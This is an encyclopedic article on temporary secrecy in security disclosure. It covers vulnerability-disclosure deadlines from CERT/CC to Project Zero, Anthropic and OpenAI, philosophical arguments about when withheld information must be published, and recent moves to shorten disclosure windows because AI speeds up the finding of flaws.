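# Restoring transparency after temporary safety secrecy, and when delayed disclosure becomes a violation

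## Temporary secrecy and delayed disclosure: the basic terms

Organisations that have promised to be open about safety sometimes hold information back for a time because publishing it at once would do harm. This practice is long established in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used program usually tells its maker privately, waits for the repair, and then publishes an account of the flaw. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same with flaws that their systems find in other people's software. They also have to decide whether to delay disclosing their own security incidents or publishing the safety documents they have promised.

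In a *suspension*, an organisation temporarily withholds information it would otherwise publish, with the stated aim of preventing harm. The *restoration* is the later publication of that information, in full or in stages. During a suspension, the withholding looks much like a permanent cover-up to outsiders. The terms on which the organisation began withholding the information may be the only thing that distinguishes the two.

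### Flaws, fixes and exploits

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Most are ordinary programming mistakes that testing missed. A *fix*, or *patch*, is a change to the program that removes the flaw. A patch protects a machine only once it is installed. The *patch gap* is the time between a patch becoming available and users installing it. An *exploit* is a working method of attacking the vulnerability, often a short program.

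Researchers and software makers (*vendors*) refer to a vulnerability by its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label such as CVE-2020-1027. The identifier lets researchers, vendors and system administrators confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. It contains no technical detail and can be assigned while the details of the vulnerability are still secret. Google (2015) committed to having an identifier ready for every vulnerability it was going to publish without a fix, to avoid confusion when the vulnerability was first mentioned publicly.

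Schneier (2001), writing in the monthly security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, described the danger from a vulnerability as a curve over time. The danger is small while nobody knows of the flaw, rises when someone finds it, and rises again as word spreads. It grows by orders of magnitude when someone writes an exploit, because people who could never have found the flaw can now run the tool, and copies are free. A fix reduces the danger, but never to zero, because many machines go without it. Schneier called the area under this curve the *window of exposure*. Both sides of the dispute over secrecy want that area to be small. Secrecy lowers the curve by limiting how many people know of the flaw, while publication raises it for a while but may shorten it by pushing the vendor to fix the flaw sooner.

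Culp (2001), the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, made the vendors' case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Culp pointed to five computer worms (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine) that had attacked networks over the previous year. All five used vulnerabilities for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code, including its file names. Culp argued that administrators need the patch but not an account of how the flaw works.

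The worms are weaker evidence for secrecy *before* a fix than they seem. By Culp's own account, the patches came out well before the worms, in some cases as much as a year earlier. The episode mostly shows that published exploits hurt users who have not yet installed a fix. That is an argument for *soak time*, a wait between releasing a fix and publishing the technical details, which gives users time to install the fix.

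Secrecy can also harm users, because someone who has never heard of a flaw cannot switch off the affected feature or move to another product. It protects them only as long as attackers don't know about the flaw either. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch (1999) argued that attackers often do know. Some exploits had circulated for months or even years before anyone told the vendor, and others had surfaced between the private report and the patch. *Rediscovery* occurs when someone else independently finds the same vulnerability while it is still secret, and how much a month of secrecy protects users depends largely on how often this happens. Rauch gave no figure for it. He also had a stake in the debate as a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq, a mailing list for publishing vulnerabilities, and he conceded that it is very hard to tell which flaws attackers are using at any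 moment.

### From mailing lists to deadlines

In the early years of computer networks, people who found vulnerabilities told the vendor privately and did not publish them. After 1988, many reports went to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearing house with US government funding, which checked each report, alerted the vendor and published the vulnerability once a fix existed. According to Schneier, vendors then had no reason to hurry, because CERT/CC would not publish until there was a fix. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many vulnerabilities went unfixed for years.

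The reaction was *full disclosure*, which meant publishing the details for everyone. Its main forum was Bugtraq, which began in 1993. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman trace how hackers in the 1990s won acceptance as professional security experts, in part by negotiating full-disclosure practices. Full disclosure was more restrained than its reputation. Rauch reports that Bugtraq always encouraged posters to notify the vendor first, and that many did. But posters had no common idea of how long to wait before publishing.

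In June 2000, a researcher who wrote under the name rain forest puppy announced a personal disclosure policy on Bugtraq, after hearing from vendors that they had never had a chance to respond, or that an unwritten standard required some number of days' notice. *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000) invited others to copy or change its rules. By October, some 400 suggestions had gone into a second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000). It gave the vendor five working days to answer the researcher's email, which people have often misread as a deadline for the repair. A vendor who answered, and then sent news at least every five working days, could expect whatever time the repair took, "within fair reason". If the vendor went silent, the researcher was free to publish.

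Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish each vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. The centre could move the date earlier or later in extenuating circumstances, such as active exploitation (the use of a vulnerability against real targets) or a flaw whose repair required changing a technical standard. Government Technology reported that CERT would continue to withhold exploits even after the 45 days. Previously, CERT/CC had published once the vendor had a fix, so the vendor in effect chose the date. Under the new policy, the vendor had to ask for any change to the 45-day deadline.

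CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline for disclosure. CERT/CC explains that large organisations already find this deadline tough and that a shorter one would not realistically help. It also argues against staying quiet until a fix exists, because researchers who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

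In July 2014, *Announcing Project Zero* (Evans, 2014) introduced a Google team that would look for vulnerabilities in any software that large numbers of people depend on. The team would report each vulnerability only to the vendor and later open the report in a public database, "typically once a patch is available". The announcement did not specify a number of days. The team became known for its 90-day deadline, which was based on the experience described in Project Zero (2019). Google's researchers had let vendors set the timing for over a decade, and many fixes had taken more than six months and some had never come.

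In 2015, Google called its 90-day deadline a middle-of-the-road choice. Yahoo also used 90 days, CERT/CC used 45, and the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme then owned by HP, used 120. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reported that the Zero Day Initiative had recently cut its deadline from 180 days, and that Microsoft objected that faster is not always better. Google's choice of 90 days was therefore based more on comparison with other deadlines than on any calculation of harm. Google did have some evidence that vendors could meet the deadline, since they had fixed 85% of the 154 Project Zero bugs fixed by February 2015 within 90 days. That figure leaves out bugs that still had no fix, so it somewhat overstates how often vendors met the deadline.

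These arrangements are all generally called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a vulnerability privately to whoever can fix it and publishing it later, on agreed or announced terms. Project Zero has applied the phrase only to the older model, in which the vendor sets the disclosure date, and presents its own deadline as a departure from that model. In the wider sense, both are coordinated disclosure, but they differ in who decides when the secrecy ends.

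### The parts of a suspension

Any suspension has the same few parts, whether or not anyone has written them down. Project Zero's current rule, the *90+30 policy*, is a useful example because nearly all of its parts are explicit.

| Part | In Project Zero's case |
|---|---|
| The promise suspended | Every bug the team finds will appear in a public database |
| The harm feared | Attackers use the details before users have a fix |
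| What is withheld, and from whom | The technical report, from nearly everyone outside the team and the vendor |
| The event that starts the clock | The team notifies the vendor |
| The end | Day 90 if there is no fix; otherwise 30 days after the fix |
| The power to extend | The team may allow 14 more days for a fix that is nearly ready |
| The restoration | The team opens the database entry to the public |

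The *disclosure window* is the time between the private report and the date on which details are due, and the 14 extra days are a *grace period*. If a vendor ships a fix on day 47, the details are published on day 77, and if it ships one on day 83, they are published on day 113. If the vendor has no fix and no grace period, they are published on day 90. This is earlier than in the day-83 case because the additional 30 days are meant to give users time to install a fix.

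Small differences in these parts matter, including which event starts the clock. CERT/CC counts 45 days from when it receives a report and forwards the report to the vendor as soon as practical, so the vendor may have slightly less than 45 days. Under RFPolicy, the clock started when the researcher sent the email. A researcher who could find no contact address was to email five guessed addresses, whether or not they existed.

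An organisation can also withhold only some information, or withhold it only from some people. CERT/CC tells some outsiders early, including experts who can help and operators of critical infrastructure at risk. When several informed parties agree to keep a vulnerability secret until a set date, the agreement is an *embargo*. Schneier disliked such selective early access; in 2001 CERT was giving paying subscribers immediate access to information that the public got after 45 days. Project Zero has been trialling a different kind of partial disclosure since 2025. Willis explained in announcing the trial that, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability privately, the team publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but keeps the technical details secret. In Willis's view, an attacker gains little from the notice. Companies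 that build on the affected product learn that a fix should be coming, and the public can see that there is a deadline and when it expires.

### Four kinds of end

A suspension can end on a *fixed date*, as with CERT/CC's 45 days. An outsider who knows when the period began can then tell whether publication is late. The date is less fixed if whoever set it can extend it, and how much less depends largely on how often they do. Project Zero lists 10 extensions by Google beyond the ordinary grace period in 2,103 cases, which is few enough for the date to remain meaningful.

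A *target* is a weaker commitment, because a single miss does not clearly break a promise, though repeated misses are evidence that little effort is being made to meet it. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is the AI company Anthropic's policy for flaws that its Claude models find in others' software. For reports made from January 2027, it replaces a 90-day deadline with shorter periods, introduced by the words "we aim to".

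Under a *condition*, secrecy lasts until something happens, most often a fix. CERT/CC worked this way before 2000. OpenAI has a similar policy for vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its products: it keeps them non-public "until a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place", and then arranges a disclosure date with the reporter. A condition ties secrecy to the harm that justifies it, but the party with the most to gain from silence may also control whether the condition is ever met, and may be the only one who knows whether it has been.

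Finally, a policy may set *no end* at all. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which governs flaws the company finds in other people's software, contains the sentence "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." It lists circumstances in which publication may follow, such as the vendor's permission, credible evidence of active exploitation, or a vendor who does not respond, but none of them obliges the company to publish. OpenAI calls this stance developer-friendly and ties it to changes in how vulnerabilities are discovered as AI systems get better at reasoning about code. Even if the reason is a good one, no report under this policy can become *overdue*, in the sense of still being unpublished after the date or condition that the governing policy or law set, with no valid extension.

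### When a delay is wrong

People who complain that a disclosure is late may mean one of three things. The first is that the organisation has broken its own policy, which is possible only if the policy sets a date or condition for disclosure. The second is that it has broken a law. Some laws set deadlines for reporting incidents or publishing documents, and a company's own policy cannot extend them. The third is that the organisation is complying with its policy but keeping information secret after the reason for secrecy has gone.

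This last complaint is the hardest to establish, because it requires a judgement about the harm and the organisation holds most of the facts. Some cases are fairly clear. If a vendor announces that it will never fix a flaw, there is no fix to wait for, so Project Zero publishes without waiting for day 90. If a project publicly posts the corrected source code, Project Zero considers that usually equivalent to disclosure, since attackers study patches to work out what they repair. Further silence mainly keeps defenders uninformed. CERT/CC's practice before 2000 is arguably another case, because it kept to its rule of waiting for a fix even when no one was working on one.

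One of the three complaints can apply without the others. A company that publishes a day late has broken its policy, but it may have harmed no one and broken no law. OpenAI's outbound policy states that it creates no contract and confers no rights, so under its own terms, a breach gives nobody a claim. A company with an open-ended policy cannot break it by waiting, no matter how long it waits or how weak its reason becomes.

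### What AI companies may hold back

AI companies keep at least three kinds of things secret in this way. One is the flaws they find in other people's software. Here the company is in the same position as Project Zero, in that someone else must write the fix and the finder usually has little to hide.

When an intruder gets into a company's systems, or one of the company's models gets into somebody else's, the company holds the evidence, decides when it has contained the problem, and is embarrassed by disclosure. A policy for disclosing flaws in others' software does not cover these incidents. Anthropic's policy, for example, applies to vulnerabilities it discovers in open-source software and in closed-source software it has authority to examine, so the policy's deadlines do not apply to an incident at Anthropic itself.

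The main safety document is the *system card* (Google calls it a model card), a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what it found. A developer might fairly withhold passages that could help someone misuse the model until it has better safeguards. But a system card as a whole has no equivalent of a missing patch to wait for, and a developer that publishes one late may simply not have finished writing it. In that case nobody has claimed that the delay prevents harm, so it is not a suspension.

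## The ethical case for secrecy with an end date

Whether an organisation has kept a secret too long depends on what its reason for secrecy justified. Philosophers and legal scholars have developed most of the argument about temporary secrecy by considering governments, which owe openness to their citizens. Some of their conclusions need adjusting for an organisation that owes openness because it promised to publish.

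### Who has to give a reason

Secrecy is not wrong in itself, and the philosopher Sissela Bok made this a starting point of *Secrets* (1982). She contrasted secrecy with lying, writing that "every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not" (quoted in Lee, *Bok*, a page of extracts from the book). Kirkus Reviews noted that she thought no single criterion could separate good secrets from bad, because secret practices protect some people's liberty, impair other people's, and tend to spread.

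Bok's case for allowing secrets is mostly about individuals. In another extract that Lee reproduces, she ties control over secrecy to human autonomy, because people need it to protect what they are, intend, do and own. An organisation has plans and property, but no sense of identity to lose in the way a person has, so the argument justifies its secrecy less strongly. A promise to publish removes most of the justification that remains. A person who never promised to publish a diary needs no reason to keep it private, but an organisation that told the public it would publish its findings needs a reason for as long as it withholds them.

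Some reasons don't justify secrecy. A 2010 law review article by Lane, Schwarz and Berman, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes allowing presidential secrecy only when there is a risk of significant harm to the nation. Harm to the political prospects of the officials in office would carry no weight. For a company, the equivalent would be embarrassment or lost sales.

### The publicity test

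In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for telling respectable reasons from bad ones. Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general rule on which someone acts, is "incompatible with publicity". In one of Kant's examples, a state has promised aid to another, and now its own survival seems to depend on getting out of the promise. Its ruler argues that he made the promise as sovereign, but that as the state's highest official he may release the state from it. Had he announced this rule beforehand, other states would have avoided the alliance. The rule works only while others are ignorant of it, and Kant took that as a sign that it is unjust.

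Passing Kant's publicity test proves little about whether a rule is just. Kant accepted that a ruler with irresistible power can announce an unjust rule and lose nothing by it. The test also applies to the rule rather than to each act under it, so it leaves room for secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who cannot announce the date of an operation against a local mafia, because the mafiosi would hide, but can announce that they sometimes make surprise raids.

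That example also shows that the test's result depends too much on how the rule is worded. The test condemns a decent police operation if the rule includes the date of the raid, but hardly anything fails if the rule is vague enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a partial repair by David Luban, on which exposure counts against a rule only if people would frustrate it on grounds that are at least partly morally justifiable. The mafia has no such grounds for hiding, so its evasion would not count against the raid.

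With Luban's repair, the test gives a usable answer for software flaws. Attackers would exploit details published before a fix exists, and that reaction has no moral standing, so an organisation can openly adopt the rule of withholding details until users can protect themselves. If its real rule were instead to withhold them until journalists lost interest, customers who learned of this would rightly stop trusting the organisation.

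The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought some acts may be right only if few people know they are permissible. If everyone believed useful lies were legitimate, the general sentiment against lying would decay. He added that this opinion should itself stay comparatively secret. The argument has some force for a single act, but much less for an organisation that makes standing promises, because the discovery of one deception would lower the value of all its promises.

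John Rawls revived the publicity requirement in political philosophy with *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choosing principles for their society must assume that everyone will know what those principles are. This excludes any principle that works only while people are mistaken about it. Like Kant's test, the requirement applies to principles, so it does not forbid keeping a particular secret under a rule that everyone knows.

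### Deciding in public to keep a secret

Governments usually defend secrecy as necessary. Gabriel Schoenfeld defended the secrecy around the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, by arguing that self-preservation is the most fundamental business of a democracy. A 2026 post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association) replies that a government needs a principle that permits it to exceed the normal limits on its power, and that necessity does not obviously provide one.

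*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* finds two grounds for secrecy in Thompson's article *Democratic Secrecy* (1999): that the secrecy is necessary, and that it satisfies "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The first-order secret is the particular thing withheld. Second-order publicity means that the rules for withholding things of that kind, and the decision to have such rules, are public. The United States, for example, publishes its rules for classifying documents in an executive order, so citizens can dispute the rules without seeing classified documents.

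Officials cannot ask the public to approve a secret without revealing it. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) deals with this by spreading consent over time. At Time One, the public decides how much transparency to give up. At Time Two, officials keep secrets under that decision, and the public may be unable to judge what they do. At Time Three, the public can evaluate what they did. Pozen considers this arrangement a victory for democracy, not just a concession to practical need, if officials apply their authority faithfully and submit to review afterwards. Publication at the end is therefore part of what the public agreed to, and officials who never publish take more secrecy than the public authorized.

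A private organisation does not hold a vote at Time One. The closest equivalent is a policy that it publishes before the first case arises and that people then rely on. Such a policy is weaker than consent because the organisation wrote the terms alone, but it does fix those terms before the organisation has anything particular to hide.

Thompson also allowed for secrecy that is temporary or partial. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Thompson and Amy Gutmann distinguished particular secrets, about identifiable sources and targets, from general secrets about higher-level plans and goals. Pozen suggests that legislators could permit particular secrets and forbid general ones. He also reports a proposal by the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser, under which a president who modifies, revokes, suspends or waives a published executive order would have to publish a notice saying so. Citizens would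 learn that a public rule was no longer in force, even if they learned nothing about what the government was doing in the meantime.

### Deep and shallow secrets

In 1988, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished between *shallow secrets* and *deep secrets*. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said, the discussion is a shallow secret. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, it is a deep secret. She can ask about a meeting she knows of, or start looking for another job, but she can do nothing about one she doesn't know happened.

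Pozen adapted the distinction to governments, where depth is a matter of degree because some people usually know of a secret and others don't. Depth depends on how many people know that something is being withheld, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they know it. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its very existence, so that nobody else can check or influence what they do. It is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that they are being denied information and can roughly estimate what it is.

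The generality problem from Kant's test also applies here. Everybody in wartime America knew that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that one of them was atomic. Whether the programme was a deep secret depends on which of these facts counts as the secret. Pozen has no general solution, but asks whether the known facts gave people meaningful notice. By that standard, a company's statement that it "sometimes withholds security information" would give very little notice.

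An end date is easier to enforce when a secret is shallow, meaning that outsiders know it exists. People who know about a report can ask when it is due and notice if the date passes. If nobody outside knows, the organisation can set a date, miss it and set another, and no one will complain. Project Zero keeps its secrets shallow by announcing early that it has reported a flaw while withholding the details.

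A shallow secret can still be illegitimate. Condon points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct. The National Security Archive's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) called Pozen's conclusion, that there is a vast space between total exposure and total darkness, "very troubling" for advocates of freedom of information. The worry is reasonable, since a government could acknowledge many secrets and never release any of them. People who know that a secret exists can press for its disclosure, but they still need to argue that disclosure is due.

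### Why the duty comes back

Here is such an argument, for a secret whose stated purpose is to prevent harm.

1. The organisation owes publication, because it promised to publish or because of its position.
2. Publishing now would do harm that is worse than the delay. This outweighs the duty for the time being but does not cancel it. The people to whom the organisation owes publication could release it from the duty, and they have not done so.
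3. The harm is all that permits the withholding. The permission therefore covers only the details that would cause the harm, only the audiences through whom it would come about, and only the time during which it would still occur.
4. When the harm passes, nothing outweighs the duty, and the organisation owes what it owed at step 1.

Nobody has to request disclosure at step 4, because the duty at step 1 did not depend on a request. A museum that closes a gallery for roof repairs does not wait for a petition before reopening it. Some disclosure duties do begin with a request, as under the US Freedom of Information Act. But Pozen points out that a person must already know something about a record to request it, so such laws work poorly against deep secrets. If restoring transparency required a request, an organisation could escape its promise most easily when it had hidden the information best.

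Step 2 is the most open to dispute, since one might hold that a grave enough danger permanently ends the duty to disclose. For some information, the danger may never pass. Under this argument, that information would have no disclosure date, but the organisation must still publish everything around it and reconsider the secrecy when circumstances change.

A new reason for secrecy may also replace the old one. Once a flaw has a fix, secrecy may still be justified while users adopt the fix. The organisation has to give this as a new reason and show how long it lasts, because the original permission covered only the period before the fix.

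An end date is a forecast of when the danger will have passed. If the danger lasts longer than expected, there is a case for an extension. If it ends sooner, step 3 requires the organisation to publish before the date, even though the policy would allow it to wait.

### Objections

Announcing that a secret exists can cause the harm that the secrecy is meant to prevent. Thompson conceded that "some policies and processes require obscurity", and Pozen gives examples. If the CIA is plotting to kill a foreign prime minister, even a vague notice draws attention to the agency. If the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) are studying the first cases of an unknown virus, a bare announcement could start a panic and stigmatise the sick.

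Even then, an agency can usually disclose something. It can publish its general rule on secrecy in advance. Under freedom of information laws, an authority may give a *Glomar response*, in which it refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a rule allowing such responses can survive publicity, provided that the public can debate the legitimate grounds for them and that procedural checks exist. An agency can also inform someone outside its own circle. US law lets a president limit notice of some covert actions to eight congressional leaders, but the president must still notify them. Pozen adds that the CDC is expert in the medical harms and benefits of early warning. It has no special skill in weighing these against other considerations, and if it tells no one, it makes that judgement alone. Where even a hint would be dangerous, the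 agency should disclose that it kept a secret, along with the information itself, once the danger has passed.

A harder problem is that an organisation which judges its own extensions can always find a reason for another. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* discusses how democracies can combat this kind of abuse when they have themselves authorised the power. By Pozen's account, the *Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons perhaps four years after the agency set them up, and a Justice Department opinion on torture leaked after nearly two years. Officials did not decide to end the secrecy in either case.

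Outside review helps somewhat. The US court that reviews foreign intelligence surveillance has approved nearly every order put before it, though Pozen notes that it also makes officials modify orders first and justify what they do. Congressional leaders who were briefed in secret under George W. Bush pushed back little. Pozen thinks it matters more what kinds of people know a secret than how many do. A handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law, might stop an assassination plot that any number of intelligence officers would let through. A private organisation can also fix the date, and the permitted grounds for moving it, before it has a secret to protect. Outsiders can then count the extensions and check each against those grounds. They still cannot tell whether the organisation is exaggerating the danger, at least until it publishes. With a hash commitment, a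 published fingerprint of the withheld text, they can later check that nobody rewrote it.

Some defenders of secrecy object that promised publication makes people less candid. Leiden University's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) reports that the UK government refused to disclose the minutes of Cabinet meetings about military action in Iraq, claiming that effective Cabinet government required secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the risk that civil servants who know others may read their documents will settle awkward matters by word of mouth, leaving little to publish.

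Pozen replies that candour requires only that the content of a discussion stay private, so it gives no reason to hide that the discussion took place. The justices of the US Supreme Court are known to confer in private, and they seem to deliberate well enough. Ferejohn, in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, observes that the justices take notes at these conferences and that some notes are published later. This evidence is only suggestive, since no one can count the remarks that a justice decided not to make. In most suspensions, however, the organisation has promised only to publish what it found or did, such as a flaw, an incident or a test result, and it can keep that promise without revealing who argued for what. Candour is also a separate reason for secrecy from preventing harm, and it does not expire when a fix comes out. An organisation that first mentions candour at that point invites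 the suspicion that it was looking for a new reason to stay secret.

Finally, publication may come too late for the people the organisation owed it to. Someone whose computer was attacked during the wait cannot use the report to prevent the attack. Pozen argues similarly that a government assassination plot still counts as a deep secret if citizens learn of it just after the assassination, because they have lost any chance to influence it. He regards delayed disclosure as second-best in theory, though it may be the best option in practice.

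Later publication is still useful, though it does not make up for that loss. The victim can find out what happened and who was responsible. Other software makers can look for the same mistake. Everyone can check whether the danger was as great as the organisation claimed. If lateness ended the duty to publish, an organisation could escape any such promise just by waiting long enough. The objection does show that delay does harm from the first day, mostly to people who had no say in it. That is a reason to release early any information they could safely act on, such as advice to switch off a feature, even if the full explanation has to wait.

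## How disclosure policies set deadlines and exceptions

Outsiders' ability to hold an organisation to its disclosure policy depends on details such as which event starts the countdown, who may change the deadline, and whether the organisation promises to publish or only says it intends to. The main published policies set fixed deadlines of between about a week and 120 days, except OpenAI's, which sets none. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other. Both argued that AI makes flaws easier to find and therefore harder to keep secret.

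### The range of deadlines

The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, has the longest fixed window, at 120 days. If a vendor never responds, the programme may publish 15 business days after its first attempt to make contact. In August 2022 it added shorter windows for flaws that an earlier patch failed to fix, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). A vendor gets 30 days for a critical flaw that attackers are likely to exploit, 60 days for a critical or high-severity flaw that the old patch partly blocks, and 90 days for a less severe flaw that attackers are not expected to exploit. Dustin Childs, the programme's communications manager, complained that it had been paying for the same bugs more than once.

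Linux developers work with much shorter limits, partly because their embargo starts later. The groups that package Linux for users, known as distributions, share a private mailing list for security flaws. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* caps an embargo on that list at 14 days, prefers fewer than seven, and asks people reporting flaws not to request more. Anyone who finds a flaw in the kernel, the core of Linux, must tell the kernel's security team and wait for a fix before telling the list. In those cases the 14 days cover testing and packaging a finished fix, whereas a 90-day window has to cover writing it.

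Openwall also logs how long each embargo lasts. An entry from early 2026, for flaws in the Linux security component AppArmor, shows 14.15 days, about three and a half hours over the limit. The participants had agreed to wait for the patches even if that meant a slight overrun. Once an embargo ends, the reporter has to post the flaw to a public list. Reporters who had also shared separate exploit code had to publish it within seven more days, until Solar Designer (2023) relaxed the rule in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*.

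The Linux kernel security team has been less exact about deadlines. An older edition of the kernel documentation's *Security bugs* set a default of about seven days from report to disclosure but left the final decision to the team. In a later edition, the team leaves disclosure to other groups and promises to keep the reports it receives, and its discussions of them, confidential "in perpetuity". The fix becomes public, but the team never has to publish the report. In May 2026 the kernel developers adopted the opposite rule for flaws found with AI. New documentation by Willy Tarreau, summarised in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, says to treat AI-assisted reports as public from the start, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at the same time.

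GNOME, which makes a desktop environment for Linux, cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for every report made from 1 August 2026, and it publishes sooner if a fix arrives. In Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026), Michael Catanzaro, who tracks the project's security reports, gave two reasons for rejecting immediate disclosure. Reporters rarely say they used AI, so a special rule for AI-assisted reports would require guesswork, and immediate disclosure could push maintainers (the people who look after a program's code) to rush a fix.

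According to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*, GNOME's maintainers usually fix a flaw within one to three weeks or leave it until the deadline, so the last 60 days of the old window achieved very little. This reasoning is more specific than what most policies offer for their deadlines, though it rests on Catanzaro's experience rather than published counts. The new deadline also depends on somebody making the reports public when they fall due. Catanzaro planned to stop taking new reports on 1 November, and as of July nobody had agreed to replace him.

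### Project Zero's rule from 2014 to 2025

Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline from 2014 onwards but repeatedly changed what happened when a vendor fixed a flaw early or slightly late. Google described the original rule as releasing details after 90 days or as soon as the vendor released a fix. In early 2015, Project Zero published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had failed to fix in time. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that Project Zero then added the 14-day grace period and stopped setting deadlines on weekends and public holidays. In one case before this change, a vendor's monthly update had been due two days after the deadline. Of 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 238, or about 12%, during the grace period.

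Willis (2020) announced this rule for flaws reported from January 2020: "Full 90 days by default, regardless of when the bug is fixed." The details of a flaw fixed on day 20 would still come out on day 90, so a fast vendor's users had longer to install the fix than a slow vendor's users. The 90+30 rule replaced this in 2021. Details then came out sooner than under the 2020 rule if the vendor fixed the flaw before day 60, and later if the fix came between day 60 and day 90.

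ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* noted that many research teams model their policies on Project Zero's, and that Facebook's researchers followed its 2020 rule within months.

Project Zero introduced early notices in July 2025 to address a different delay. Even after a chipmaker fixes its driver, a phone remains vulnerable until the phone's maker includes the fix in an update. Willis called this the *upstream patch gap*. He conceded that the notices might only bring unwelcome attention to a vendor whose product no other companies build on.

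On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed 44 unfixed flaws still within their deadlines, 33 of them reported to Apple. Another six had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the team was publishing missed deadlines by its own employer.

### Project Zero's move to 30 days

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the 90+30 rule. Under its new policy, *Full X*, it publishes each flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X starts at 90 and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* gives the team's three reasons, all of which concern large language models (LLMs), AI systems that can now find flaws and help write exploits.

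- **Rediscovery:** LLMs help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and make it more likely that several people will find the same one while it is still secret.
- **Patches:** LLMs shorten the time an attacker needs to turn a patch into an exploit. Project Zero now treats a delay of zero as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", and argues that soak time gives users a false sense of secrecy.
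- **Volume:** The team finds several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year. It can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each flaw counts as fixed, or whether the grace period applies.

The security analyst Himanshu Anand had made a similar case six months earlier, in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. He argued that a 90-day window assumes that nobody else has found the flaw, that anyone who does will take their time, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. He thought all four had failed. How far they have failed has to be measured, but the argument from volume does not depend on the answer, because a team with too many reports to negotiate over needs a simpler rule.

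Full X initially seems to conflict with the argument against soak time. The details of a flaw fixed on day 20 came out 30 days after the fix under 90+30, but come out 70 days after it under Full 90. If silence after a patch mostly gives false comfort, Full 90 prolongs that false comfort when vendors work quickly. The wait falls to 40 days under Full 60 and 10 days under Full 30, and a vendor can end it early by asking Project Zero to publish.

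That request is one of three exceptions left in the policy. Project Zero may also publish at its discretion when others have already made the details public, and flaws that attackers are already exploiting fall under a separate Google policy with a seven-day deadline. *应对 AI 漏洞挖掘挑战* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that all three bring publication forward. Project Zero has dropped the grace period but says it will still sometimes allow extra time for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that it kept secret for 216 days. Coverage of the policy gives no criteria for when hardware qualifies.

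### Anthropic's change, and the dispute over severity

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed on 16 November. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the disclosure window falls from 90 days to 30 for those of high or critical severity, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch, instead of 45, before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer does not reply, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Reports already in progress keep their old deadlines.

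Anthropic's reasons overlap with Project Zero's. Its old policy assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that two finders were unlikely to find the same flaw, but Anthropic no longer believes either. For fixes that can't be made faster, such as those to critical infrastructure or a technical standard, it will agree on a timetable with the vendor. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The new timelines do not cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service that checks open-source projects with Anthropic's models.

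Both organisations accept that AI speeds up attackers, but only Anthropic kept a separate soak time. They disagree about which attackers matter. A published explanation adds little for attackers who can have a model reconstruct the flaw from the patch, but it may help others a lot. Project Zero's rule makes sense if enough dangerous attackers can now reconstruct flaws this way, and Anthropic's does if waiting a month still stops many of the others from exploiting the flaw while users update.

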